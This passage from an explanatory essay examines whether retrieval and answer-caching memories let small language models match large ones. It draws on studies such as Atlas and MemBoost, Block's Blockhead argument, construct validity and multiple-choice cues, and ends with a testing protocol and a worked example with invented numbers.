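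Atlas's lead over GPT-3 depends on how it answered the questions. Izacard and colleagues ran each question four times with the options rotated and added up the probabilities, which cancels a preference for particular letters. With a single run, Atlas scored 43.4%, just below GPT-3. The same kind of model without passages scored 36.1% in a single run, so retrieval did help. But Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and no passages, scored 67.5%, so better training had already raised scores on this exam far more than retrieval did.

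To find leaked questions, Izacard and colleagues checked by hand the cases where a passage repeated at least three quarters of a question's length. They estimated that the web passages contained 2.8% of the exam. Removing suspect passages lowered the score from 56.4% to 55.8% in a version trained on all subjects together. They didn't report the same check for the 47.9% score, but a 0.6-point loss would leave most of the four-point lead.

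A different experiment gives better evidence that Atlas takes facts from its documents. Izacard and colleagues trained Atlas on the 2017 answers to questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club a footballer plays for. With a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, it gave the correct 2017 answer 57.7% of the time. When they replaced this with a 2020 copy, without retraining Atlas, it gave the correct 2020 answer 53.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a model without documents.

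### Where a bigger library stops helping

By 2024, researchers could run the comparison on several sizes of modern open models. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) assembled 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, and put the three best passages in the prompt. The table shows Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

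| Test | Alone | With the datastore | Does it overtake the larger model alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 77.0 | Yes |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | Yes |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 49.3 | No |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 39.4 | No |

The larger model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, is less than twice the size of the smaller one, but retrieval still did not make up for the difference in size on the two exams that call for more reasoning. Shao and colleagues suspect this is partly because the stored text lacks textbooks and medical papers.

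More documents don't always help with facts either. On Natural Questions, retrieving from Wikipedia alone gave the same score, 34.6, as retrieving from the whole datastore. The benchmark's answers come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the other trillion or so tokens added little.

For the question-answering tests, Shao and colleagues removed passages that were near-copies of test items. They also compared results with no filter and with stricter filters on Natural Questions and text prediction. Filtering barely changed the Natural Questions score. Text prediction was much better without a filter, so a good part of the gain there came from wording shared with the test text. Some of the gain remained when passages could share no more than eight words in a row with that text. The published comparison doesn't cover TriviaQA or the two exams.

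### A model that doesn't memorise

All these models also carry facts in their parameters. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep most facts out of the parameters from the start. They turned a large sample of Wikipedia into a database of 54.6 million facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value (for example, Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769). In the training text, they inserted a lookup before each fact. They trained the model to write the lookup but not to predict the value that came back, so training did little to make it memorise the date.

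In the table, FactScore is the share of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model must supply a missing fact, and the PopQA questions are about little-known subjects.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Model with the database, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Same model, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
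| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The small model with the database came close to a model 18 times its size on two tests and far surpassed it on obscure subjects. Llama 3.1 8B, a later and better-trained model, scored only 29.4 on the same PopQA questions, so parameters seem to be a poor place to store rare facts. With the database off, the small model did worse than the ordinary one, as expected if it had stored fewer facts.

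T-REx is a somewhat suspect test because its questions come word for word from Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues also gave an old GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters the four best Wikipedia articles a search found for each question. The model scored 75.8 because the search could nearly always find the original sentence. Llama 2, which had neither the articles nor the database, scored fifteen points lower.

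The gains are also limited to facts about named things, such as Napoleon's birthday. On five tests of general language understanding, the model with the database did about as well as the ordinary model of the same size.

### Why facts transfer more readily than reasoning

A fact like Napoleon's birth date is short and stays the same whatever the question. The model has to recognise that it needs the date, find it and copy it. Shao and colleagues conclude that models learn to do this early in training. On the two trivia tests, retrieval helped the Pythia models, trained on up to 300 billion tokens, much as it helped the OLMo models, trained on up to two trillion tokens of better text. On MMLU, retrieval helped OLMo but barely helped the Pythia models, which scored near chance even with 12 billion parameters.

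A reasoning step depends on results specific to the problem. A textbook can supply the formula for Ms. Chen's car loan, since the formula is a fact that applies to any loan, but the small model has to compute the $340 in charges when she puts $150 down. If it gets that figure wrong, the steps that follow will be wrong too.

Searching is also harder when a question needs several facts. If a search finds each fact 80% of the time, and misses are independent, it finds all the facts for a three-fact question only 51% of the time. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the memory added 28.9 points on questions about one fact and 12.0 on questions about several. The large model had the whole conversation and didn't need to search, and its score dropped much less between the two types of question.

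These effects fit into one line. Let r be the share of questions for which the search finds what the model needs, u the model's accuracy when it has it, and s its accuracy otherwise. Then

accuracy with a memory = r·u + (1 − r)·s

Suppose the memory returns the right passage 80% of the time (r = 0.8), and a small model answers correctly 60% of the time with that passage (u = 0.6) and 10% of the time without it (s = 0.1). The small model then gets 50% of questions right. That beats a large model without the memory on private facts, where the large model might get 15%, but loses on exam questions where the large model gets 65%. Size raises both u and s. A memory can make up for a low s but not a low u, which is why Pandey's small models still failed so often when given the right passage.

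### A test on biology and chemistry

If this account is right, a memory should help more with scientific questions that depend on a missing fact than with those that require working something out. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) provides a partial check. The memory it studies is a table inside the model. Short sequences of input tokens select entries, which are lists of numbers, and the model adds them to its internal calculations. The model doesn't read these entries as text, so the results may not carry over to retrieved text.

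The biology tasks use laboratory protocols. The table gives the percentage correct, without fine-tuning.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B alone | With memory | Qwen3-8B alone | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a protocol | 46 | 53 | 60 | 60 |
| Detect errors in a protocol | 56 | 56 | 60 | 61 |
| Put the steps in order | 22 | 22 | 39 | 43 |

The results for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 disagree, so they don't confirm the prediction. Qwen2.5 fits it, gaining seven points on questions about a protocol, the task closest to factual recall, and nothing on error detection or ordering. Qwen3 comes closer to the reverse, gaining nothing on the protocol questions, one point on error detection and four on ordering.

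Bi and colleagues also grouped questions by how the model behaved without the memory. On chemistry questions where its reasoning had gone wrong, the memory added 4.71 points. On chemistry questions where its answers varied between attempts, scores fell by 4.45 and 3.81 points in two comparisons, while scores on the matching biology questions rose by about two points. Bi and colleagues think the memory sometimes supplies a missing association and sometimes disturbs reasoning that was working.

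The first explanation would reconcile the gain on faulty reasoning with the idea that facts transfer best, since a reasoning step can fail because the model lacks a fact. The gain could also come from how the questions were chosen. If researchers pick questions because a model did badly on them, almost any change to the model will tend to raise the score. A test with shuffled memory entries would have shown how much of the 4.71 points came from the entries' content.

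In the same study, a small model beat a much stronger one at improving molecules, but memory had almost nothing to do with it. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with a rule for when to use the memory succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B without any memory had already brought it to 46%. DeepSeek's "extraction rate" was 9%, which suggests that the scoring script could find a usable answer in only one of every eleven responses.

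### One page, many questions

The main weakness of these comparisons, whether the store holds documents or answers, is that the large model usually has to work without it. Borgeaud and colleagues found that retrieval helped their 7-billion-parameter models about as much as their smallest ones. If that holds for larger models, a large model will stay ahead of a small one when both use the same store. Either kind of store can also leak test answers, since a web page may contain a test question with its answer.

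The replay ceiling doesn't apply to documents, because an encyclopedia or a transcript may contain facts that no large model has got right.

A document can also answer questions that nobody has asked before. MemBoost would save nothing if every question were asked only once. Liu and colleagues asked each of their 152 questions only once, and their memory still doubled the small model's score, because a few lines about Caroline's life can help answer questions about her job, her family and her plans. The test does favor the memory in one respect, because its questions are about the conversation that the memory covers, so the memory was sure to hold most of the information needed.

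The earlier results on Natural Questions show the same advantage. FiD reads Wikipedia passages, while RePAQ looks up stored answers. On questions with no counterpart in the training data, FiD beat RePAQ by 8.5 points, but RePAQ needs much less computation per request.

Documents are also easier to keep up to date. If Caroline marries, a service that stores answers has to find every answer based on her being single. A service that stores the conversation just adds the new remark, but its search must rank the new remark above the old one. Liu and colleagues tested such updates on a second benchmark, with 16 questions about facts that had changed. Searching by embedding alone gave the 8B model an F1 of 36.3, and adding keyword search raised it to 63.0.

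## What does such a score measure, and which tests would show more?

With Qwen3.5-2B as its small model, MemBoost answered 87.4% of requests correctly on its most repetitive stream. Users see only the answers, and it makes no difference to them which model wrote one, or when. For them, 87.4% measures how good the whole system is, including its stored answers.

Large models also rely on stored material, which makes it harder to object to a small model looking up stored answers. Training stores facts, and sometimes whole exam questions, in a model's parameters. *From Small to Large* tested whether twelve models could reconstruct 2,576 medical exam questions from the answer options alone. The two best models reconstructed about a quarter of them. They may have inferred some questions from unusual options, but others were probably in their training data. A large model should arguably lose credit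 for questions it saw in training if a small model loses credit for what it looks up.

The large models would lose little accuracy, though. The twelve models averaged 88.4% on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest, and part of that gap may arise because easier questions are also easier to reconstruct. Qwen3.5-2B, by contrast, drops from 87.4% to 37.1% without its memory.

A system's score is also specific to one combination of models, memory and requests. It predicts future results only if future requests resemble those in the test. MemBoost's 87.4% is therefore weak evidence of how well it would serve real customers, whose popular questions would be different.

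The opposing view is that capability means handling new problems, so a system that replays stored answers shows no capability, no matter how often those answers are right.

### A machine with every reply on file

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an extreme version of this idea, a machine that converses using only stored replies. Block was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers store every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, provided one of them always replies sensibly. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and again picks one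 and types its next sentence.

This machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. Philosophers now call it Blockhead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to a hash table, the standard data structure for looking up stored values. A memory that replays stored answers when a question is repeated exactly is close to being a hash table.

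Block also describes Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the games are brilliant even though Jones may barely know the rules. MemBoost resembles Jones when it escalates a question to the large model and Blockhead when it replays a stored answer. Replay keeps working after the operator switches the large model off, but escalation doesn't. In both cases, a correct answer is mainly evidence about the large model.

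Block accepts that a machine would have intelligence of its own if its designers had given it ways to learn and solve problems. Blockhead fails his test because its replies are mere echoes, produced with almost no processing. By this standard, a small model deserves some credit when it adapts the code from one AppWorld errand to complete another.

### Can a test expose a memorising machine?

Blockhead is impossible to build because it would have to store, by Block's rough estimate, 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter because he is arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible.

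For someone testing a real system, it matters a great deal. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts Block's logic but argues that a test can rule out memorisation in practice. The judge draws conversations at random from all possible ones. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of them. The probability that it still does so in more than three quarters of k random draws is then less than

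e^(−k/16)

With 1,000 draws, this is about 1 in 10^27. With 300, it is about 1 in 140 million. (Shieber gives 1 in 10^10 for 300 draws, which doesn't match the formula but makes no difference to the argument.)

A machine could still pass by storing replies to at least half of all possible conversations, but the storage it needs grows exponentially with their length. Shieber takes an estimate from physics that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits, and generously raises it to 10^200. English carries about five bits per word, so a conversation of around 140 words, less than a minute of speech, is too long for any table to cover. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises a later calculation that reduces the limit to a few seconds.

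Shieber's argument works only when the tester can draw new questions from a space too large to store. An exam like MMLU-Pro doesn't meet this condition, because it is a fixed list of questions. Its complete answer key takes up about five kilobytes, and the key to the 768 questions behind MemBoost's streams takes up about 320 bytes.

Such spaces are easy to find. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. If the price, deposit and monthly payment in Ms. Chen's question can each take 1,000 values, and the term can run from 1 to 60 months, the question has 60 billion versions. A table of the answers would be enormous, but a few lines of code applying the textbook formula would answer them all.

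Some philosophers think this is also the right reply to Block. *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) argues that Blockhead's verbal behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence, and concludes that the example even supports a form of behaviourism. The dispute is hard to settle for a machine that has a reply to everything. It matters less for a system like MemBoost, because a tester can find the gaps in its memory by asking new questions.

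### Skill and the ability to gain it

If a test uses new questions, we have to decide how new they should be. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills. Gurevich (2024) explains in *On a measure of intelligence* that a score at chess or Go measures one skill, and a developer can raise that score by adding training data or built-in knowledge. To judge intelligence, we would also need to know how much data and built-in knowledge the system had, and how different the test was from anything it had practised.

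Chollet's measure of that distance is

generalisation difficulty = H(test solution | training solution) / H(test solution)

H(test solution) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a solution to the test task. The top line is the length of the shortest such program when it can also read the best solution from training. If Ms. Chen's question is repeated exactly, the program only has to copy the stored answer, so the difficulty is close to 0. If the deposit changes from 50 to 150 dollars, the program can reuse the stored method but must also put in the new figure, so the difficulty is higher. The difficulty approaches 1 when the stored material doesn't help. Most of MemBoost's requests were exact repeats, so their difficulty was close to 0.

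Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real task because, as Gurevich notes, no program can compute H or even approximate it to within a fixed error. The ratio also depends on the programming language. If a task's ratio is 1 / 100, its difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million units longer, the same task's difficulty is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1.

Gurevich also doubts that intelligence is only the efficient acquisition of skills. He quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's definition corresponds to. But Gurevich doesn't think Chollet's approach depends on the formula. A tester can order questions from exact repeats, to repeats with changed figures, to questions on new topics, without assigning a number to any of them.

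One can also defend the system's score by appealing to Chollet, because a memory with write-back does acquire skills. After one call to the large model, MemBoost can answer a question it couldn't answer before, without any retraining. But that new skill covers only one question. In the AppWorld tests, Qwen3-4B gained more general skills, since stored solutions to other errands were enough to triple the number it completed. On Chollet's definition, that improvement should count for far more than MemBoost's, even though Qwen3-4B remained slightly behind GPT-5-mini.

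### What the number is supposed to stand for

The same score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures what its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models. They separate the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task it sets and the metric used to score the task. In a set of school maths problems, for example, the phenomenon might be mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric is the share of final answers that match the answer key.

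MemBoost's task was to answer a stream of repeated exam questions. This is a fairly good test of how well a cheap service answers people who keep asking the same things, although the repetition was artificial. It is a poor test of ability in business calculations, because a system can get most requests right without calculating anything.

Many benchmarks leave this connection unclear. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

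They suggest stating what the phenomenon excludes, for instance by saying that repeating memorised answers isn't reasoning. Researchers who included such a sentence in a paper on memory systems would have to decide whether hits count before reporting a score.

Two older checks from psychology are also useful. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should give related scores (*convergent validity*), and that the pattern of scores should separate that ability from others (*discriminant validity*). To check convergent validity, Köster and colleagues could give the system a different business exam, using the finished MemBoost memory with escalation switched off. Much of the high score should carry over if it reflected skill at business calculations, but if it reflected stored answers, the system should score about as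 well as Qwen3.5-2B does alone. A score much higher than Qwen3.5-2B's would be surprising.

### What the answer options give away

Multiple choice makes a score even harder to interpret, because a model can sometimes find the right option without understanding the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025). On items it hadn't trained on, it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, and 39% on the older MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

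MMLU-Pro has more options so that lucky guesses are rarer. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and they seem to differ from the right ones in ways a model can learn. One possible cue is that the right option is the odd one out. On GoldenSwag, which its makers had cleaned up partly to remove such cues, the trained model scored 93% without the question.

These figures don't mean that 41 points of every MMLU-Pro score come from such cues. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may not use the cues at all. But a memory might make the cues easier to use. If a small model reads several old questions with their options and right answers, it may learn what right options tend to look like without learning any business maths. No study covered here has tested this.

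Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options. In their method, *answer matching*, the model writes its own answer and a second model compares it with the gold answer. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model only has to recognise, for example, that "14.4%" and "0.144" mean the same thing.

One test used hard maths problems for which a rule-based program could check the written answers. The agreement score is 1 when two methods always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. A matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 agreement with the program. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve when they had to write the answer.

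*From Small to Large* concludes that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. The study tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six companies on the 2,576 medical questions, with and without the answer options. The twelve models averaged 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. Removing the options increased the larger model's average lead from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and the lead grew in all six pairs.

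Plain guessing may be enough to explain the wider gap. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its score is then

score = k + (1 − k)/4

Guessing raises the weaker model's score more, so the gap in scores is a quarter smaller than the gap in k. A lead of 10.1 points in the scores corresponds to a lead of about 13.5 points in k, which is almost exactly the lead the study found when the questions had no answer options.

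Guessing explains only part of the drop in the average, though. By the same formula, a score of 82.3% would mean that the models knew about 76% of the answers, but they could produce only 50.9%. Some of the questions they missed make little sense without options, such as one asking for "the true statement" about a baby molar. In other cases, the models presumably could recognise the right answer but not recall it. A language model graded the written answers, but grading errors probably explain little of the drop, since an independent veterinarian who checked 50 of the verdicts agreed with 49.

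A small model with a memory also benefits because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. A stored solution to a similar loan might be enough for it to pick the most likely of ten interest rates. When a customer asks about a loan without listing possible rates, the model has to produce the rate itself.

### A protocol for testing a memory

No single test shows whether a small model gets its answers by replay, elimination or reasoning. Each control below rules out one explanation. Several adapt recommendations by Bean and colleagues, who ask for an analysis of errors, varied wording and new items that developers haven't seen.

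| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Score each question once | A few popular questions decide the result |
| Report hits and misses separately | Replay hides failures on new questions |
| Test a plain lookup table without a small model | The small model gets credit for copying |
| Give the large model the same memory | The small model gets credit for the memory's contents |
| Fill the memory and run the test with different tasks | The memory holds solutions to the test tasks |
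| Shuffle the options and change the wording | The system relies on letters or familiar phrases |
| Ask for answers without options | The model guesses, eliminates or recognises |
| Repeat the whole test | The result depends on chance |

The tester should fill the memory first, then score each question once, with equal weight, in a separate pass. Scoring only first appearances in a stream like MemBoost's would be a mistake, because the memory can't yet contain a question when it first appears. A company that knows how often its customers ask each question can also report a score weighted by those frequencies, with clustered standard errors.

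A system should be scored on misses twice, once in normal use and once with escalation switched off, so that the small model answers them all. In normal use the system may escalate most misses, and its score then largely reflects the large model's answers. It is just as important to run the large model on the same misses, because they tend to be rare questions, which may be harder than popular ones, and a low score proves little without that comparison.

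On exact repeats, the lookup table's score is what copying alone can achieve, so any difference between it and the small model's score comes from the small model's changes to stored answers. Comparing the small model with a large model that reads the same memory shows whether the operator still needs the large model once the memory exists.

Related tasks, such as AppWorld's groups of similar errands, can end up in both the memory and the test. Even the strictest test of Agent Memory Distillation didn't fully prevent this. The tester should put each whole group in either the memory or the test. For exam questions, Ms. Chen's loan and all its variants should go on the same side.

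Tests should include both paraphrases, which keep the right answer the same, and changed deposits, which change the right answer but almost none of the words. A system that always copies will pass on the paraphrases and fail on the changed deposits. A small model that ignores its memory will do equally well or badly on both. Only a system that can tell when a stored answer applies will gain from its memory on the paraphrases without losing accuracy on the changed deposits. Shuffling the answer options is a simpler check of the same kind, and a memory that replays only the option letters will fail it.

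Someone has to remove questions that depend on the answer options, such as "Which of these is a current liability?", before giving the test without options. Answer matching can score the remaining questions.

Repeated runs should vary both the order of the requests and the random sampling of the models' answers. The order affects which answers enter the memory first, and therefore which mistakes the system repeats. Running the same stream again at temperature 0 would show almost none of this variation.

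Researchers who cannot run any of the other controls should at least score the lookup table and separate hits from misses, since both require only a log of the stored answers and hits.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a service stored a large model's answers to 100 business questions last month. The large model got 80 right. Users later corrected four of the wrong answers, so the memory now holds 84 correct answers.

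This month the service receives 1,000 requests. Each of the 100 stored questions arrives nine times, and 100 new questions arrive once each. To save money, the operator has switched off the large model. The small model copies stored answers faithfully and works out the new questions by itself. Without help, it gets 44% right on both the stored and the new questions, while the large model gets 80%.

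| System | 900 repeats | 100 new questions | All 1,000 requests | Each question once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 80% |
| Small model alone | 44% | 44% | 44.0% | 44% |
| Small model with memory | 84% | 44% | 80.0% | 64% |
| Lookup table alone | 84% | 0% | 75.6% | 42% |
| Large model with memory | 84% | 80% | 83.6% | 82% |

The small model with a memory matches the large model across all 1,000 requests, but it scores 36 points lower on new questions. Reporting only the overall score would be accurate but would leave out this gap.

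The totals are equal because the system gains 36 correct answers on repeats and loses 36 on new questions. The gain comes from only four answers that users corrected, each counted nine times, while the loss is spread over 36 different questions. When each question counts once, the system scores 64%, 16 points below the large model.

On repeated questions, the lookup table does as well as the small model, so the small model's only contribution is its 44 correct answers to new questions. The large model scores 83.6% with the same memory, so the memory helps both models and the large one is still better.

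If the operator switched the large model back on and escalated every new question to it, the system would also score 83.6% and beat the large model alone. The small model would be no better than before, but its 44% on new questions would no longer appear in the results. This is why the protocol includes a run without escalation.

The tie also depends on the share of repeats. If h is that share, the small model with a memory has an expected score of

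score = 84%·h + 44%·(1 − h)

The system matches the large model's 80% only when 90% of requests are repeats. If half were repeats, it would score 64%. In Reddy's log of customer queries, 18% were exact duplicates. At that rate, the system would score about 51%, while the large model alone would still score 80%.
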